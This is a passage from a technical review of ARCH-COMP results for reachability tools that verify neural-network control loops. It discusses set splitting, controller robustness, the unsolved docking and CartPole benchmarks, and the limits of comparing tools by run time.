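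Splitting the set is an inefficient substitute for raising the polynomial degree here. A Taylor model with only linear terms moves all quadratic terms into the remainder. Shrinking those terms by a factor of 100 requires ten parts per direction, which means 10,000 sets for four uncertain variables and a million for six. A polynomial of degree 2 keeps the quadratic terms and has at most 15 terms for four variables and 28 for six. Splitting still has practical advantages, because each run needs little memory and the runs are independent.

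Splitting works well when a loop has few uncertain variables. TORA, a cart with a rotating weight, has four such variables. With the ReLU controller, CROWN-Reach needed 12 subsets and JuliaReach needed 240. The time per subset was almost the same, at 0.24 and 0.27 seconds, so most of the difference in total time comes from the number of subsets.

The JuliaReach team says that the approximation error is hard to control with the ReLU controller. Analyzing the sigmoid and tanh controllers required no splitting and took about 0.1 seconds each. But these controllers also had an easier task, with an initial box only 0.02 to 0.03 wide instead of 0.1, and 10 control steps instead of 20. Each of the 240 subsets of the ReLU controller's initial box has about 1.7 times the volume of the entire initial box for the smooth controllers. The size of the initial set may therefore explain much of the splitting,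 and the kinks of the ReLU function only part of it.

The 2025 results for NNV support the view that a detailed set helps little if the tool simplifies it in every cycle. The NNV team divided the tanh controller's small initial box into 768 parts and the sigmoid controller's into 384, and the proofs took 64 and 118 seconds (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). JuliaReach solved both problems that year in under half a second without splitting. For the single pendulum, NNV needed 1,400 subsets and 99 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 12 subsets and 11 seconds.

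NNV's exact mode could not help because the plants in these problems are nonlinear and continuous-time. The developers list every problem missing from their result table as unknown because the computed sets were too conservative. These problems include the unicycle, the quadrotor and attitude control. Precision lost in converting between star sets and zonotopes is a likely cause, but the competition did not test this separately.

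Splitting can also change the result of a comparison if only some teams use it. On the double pendulum with the less robust controller, CORA failed after 5.6 seconds, while CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 subsets and JuliaReach with 72. CORA can also split sets, and did so for the navigation task. Its failure on the pendulum therefore shows that one configuration was too loose, and it might have verified the system with smaller subsets and a few more minutes.

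### How much the controller matters

In the navigation task, a robot has to pass an obstacle and end in a goal region after six seconds. The competition uses two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output layer. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, the training algorithm modelled the uncertainty of a state as a set and updated the weights using the whole set instead of single points.

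CORA needed recursive splitting and 412 seconds for the standard controller, 181 times as long as the 2.3 seconds it needed for the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 25 subsets for the robust controller instead of 640 and took a sixth of the time. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller, which it did without splitting. In 2025, NNV could also verify only the robust controller, but it needed 405 seconds and a partitioned initial set.

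For CORA, changing the weights made a larger difference than switching between CORA and CROWN-Reach did on any problem in the table, including the quadrotor. Both controllers have the same number of neurons, so neuron count cannot explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that training on sets penalises weights that spread nearby states apart, which keeps the reachable sets small and leaves fewer neurons unstable. This is a guess, because the competition reports neither the slopes of the networks nor the number of unstable neurons. The experiment also covers only one pair of controllers.

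A benchmark with "robust" in its name is not necessarily easier to verify. For the double pendulum, all three tools that tried the "more robust" controller found a violation. That controller must keep all four state variables between $-1.5$ and $1.5$, a stricter limit than the other controller's range of $-1.7$ to $2$.

### Two problems that remain open

In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another one and has to stay below a speed limit that depends on the distance:

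$$\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}, \qquad n = 0.001027.$$

No tool proved this for the full initial set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinear property, since the plant is linear. The CORA team instead reports that the computed set explodes over time, although the simulated runs look stable.

The benchmark allows little error. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106 metres, and both velocity components start between $-0.28$ and 0.28 metres per second. The worst initial state is therefore 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 metres per second, while the speed limit at this distance is 0.403. The true margin at the start is 0.007 metres per second, less than 2 percent of the speed. A verifier whose over-approximation raises the maximum speed by slightly more than this in the first steps can no longer prove the property.

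JuliaReach proved the property after its team halved the velocity range, which raised the initial margin to 0.205 metres per second, about 28 times its previous value. The success on this smaller set suggests that the nonlinear formula is not the only obstacle. CORA and JuliaReach had also settled a docking problem in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so the initial set and property seem to matter more than the plant.

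CartPole is difficult mainly because it has many control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it takes 500 steps in ten seconds, while the quadrotor has 50. From the eighth second on, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The position and angle start with a range of 0.1 in either direction, which is a hundred times as wide.

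Suppose the loop shrinks all distances by 2 percent per step. After 400 steps, the true set is well inside the limits. But if every step adds an error $r$, the errors accumulate to about $50r$, so keeping the total below about 0.001 requires $r$ to be at most 0.00002. This model is rough because the real loop does not shrink every distance at the same rate, but it shows how small each step's error must be even in a stable loop.

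CORA verified CartPole in 227 seconds after its team cut every side of the initial set to 40 percent of its length, which left 2.6 percent of the volume. Covering the full set would take 81 boxes of this size, three in each direction. If each took 227 seconds, the proof would take about five hours on one core. However, the box that CORA verified is in the centre, close to the upright position, and boxes near the edges may be harder to verify. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after 6.5 seconds on a problem called "Balancing", which is probably CartPole.

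Some tools avoid such failures by giving a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. GoTube, which took part in the 2024 competition, computes a tube around the trajectories that is correct with a confidence chosen by the user. Its developers say in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) that it accumulates no over-approximation error between steps and can therefore handle larger initial sets, for example in CartPole. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a sampling mode to NNV for networks that its exact method cannot handle. This mode's guarantee is also probabilistic, so it can miss a small set of failures.

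### When tools solve different problems

The results for immrax are not directly comparable with the others because its proofs apply to a different control loop. The other tools hold the control input constant between sampling instants, but in immrax the network updates it continuously from the current state. Immrax proved the cruise-control property in 0.12 seconds and the two smooth TORA problems in 0.04 seconds each, far less time than most of the other tools took.

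CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the single-pendulum property, while immrax correctly reported a violation. The results don't contradict each other, because immrax analyzed the pendulum with continuous feedback and the other three tools did not. With continuous feedback, a simulated run from the corner of the initial set fails to enter the safe region in time.

It is unclear whether immrax verified or falsified the attitude control property. The result table marks it as falsified, but according to the text, the team verified it. The 2025 report contains the same contradiction, and according to its discussion, immrax found a counterexample. The benchmark description may have caused the confusion, because it requires the system to avoid an unsafe region and then states that the goal is to show that this requirement does not hold. The result should not count for or against the tool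 until the team clarifies it.

The JuliaReach team also simplified the unicycle problem by modelling its small disturbance as an unknown constant, which adds only one variable for the whole run. The resulting proof took 7 seconds, but it does not cover runs in which the disturbance varies.

### What the run times measure

The teams chose their settings by hand. CORA's developers say they tuned the parameters for every benchmark to balance precision and time. JuliaReach's `abstol` ranges from $10^{-9}$ for the two pendulums to 0.5 for docking. CROWN-Reach's subsets follow a different grid for each problem, and the quadrotor's grid has eight parts in three directions and one in two others. The published times leave out the failed attempts that led to these settings. A user with a new loop would have to repeat this search, unless the tool adjusts its settings automatically during the run, as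 Wetzlinger and colleagues' adaptive algorithm does for plants without a neural controller.

A tool's run time can depend heavily on its implementation. JuliaReach's developers rewrote the libraries for Taylor models between 2025 and 2026. With the same settings, subsets and server, its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds for TORA and from 40 to 14 minutes for the double pendulum, but rose from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds for docking. CORA's time for the airplane rose from 2.7 to 6.8 seconds, although the organisers describe its times as broadly comparable. We should therefore not read much into differences of a factor of two or three between tools.

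Parallel computation can have an even larger effect. JuliaReach analysed the 240 TORA subsets one after another on a server with 64 cores. If they ran in parallel with no overhead, they would take about one second, compared with 2.9 seconds for CROWN-Reach. Assuming the double pendulum subsets also ran one after another, the same calculation gives about 23 seconds, compared with 67 for CROWN-Reach. In both cases, JuliaReach would go from slower to faster than CROWN-Reach, while both tools computed the same sets as before. The server description also lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can use one.

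A short run time does not show that a set is tight. The competition records a verdict, a time and usually a plot, but no measure of conservatism. In the cruise-control problem, the cars start at least 79 metres apart and the required distance is about 52 metres. A loose set can fit within that margin, and simple intervals were enough for immrax. In the unicycle problem, the simulated runs reach the target only at the last moment, so the JuliaReach team evaluated the Taylor model at exactly ten seconds instead of over the whole last time interval. A proof receives the same mark in both problems, though the unicycle problem requires much more precision.

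A comparison of tools could include precision by asking for the largest initial set that each tool can verify within a fixed time. The smaller sets that teams reported for the quadrotor, docking and CartPole give some of this information, but each team chose only one size. A comparison could also check the width of the final set against simulations, subject to the limitations discussed in the previous section.

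The controllers in the competition are also small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation. CROWN-Reach's developers say that its bounds scale to very large networks, but these 12 benchmarks do not test that claim. For controllers of this size, the difficult cases have wide initial sets, many control steps or narrow safety margins.
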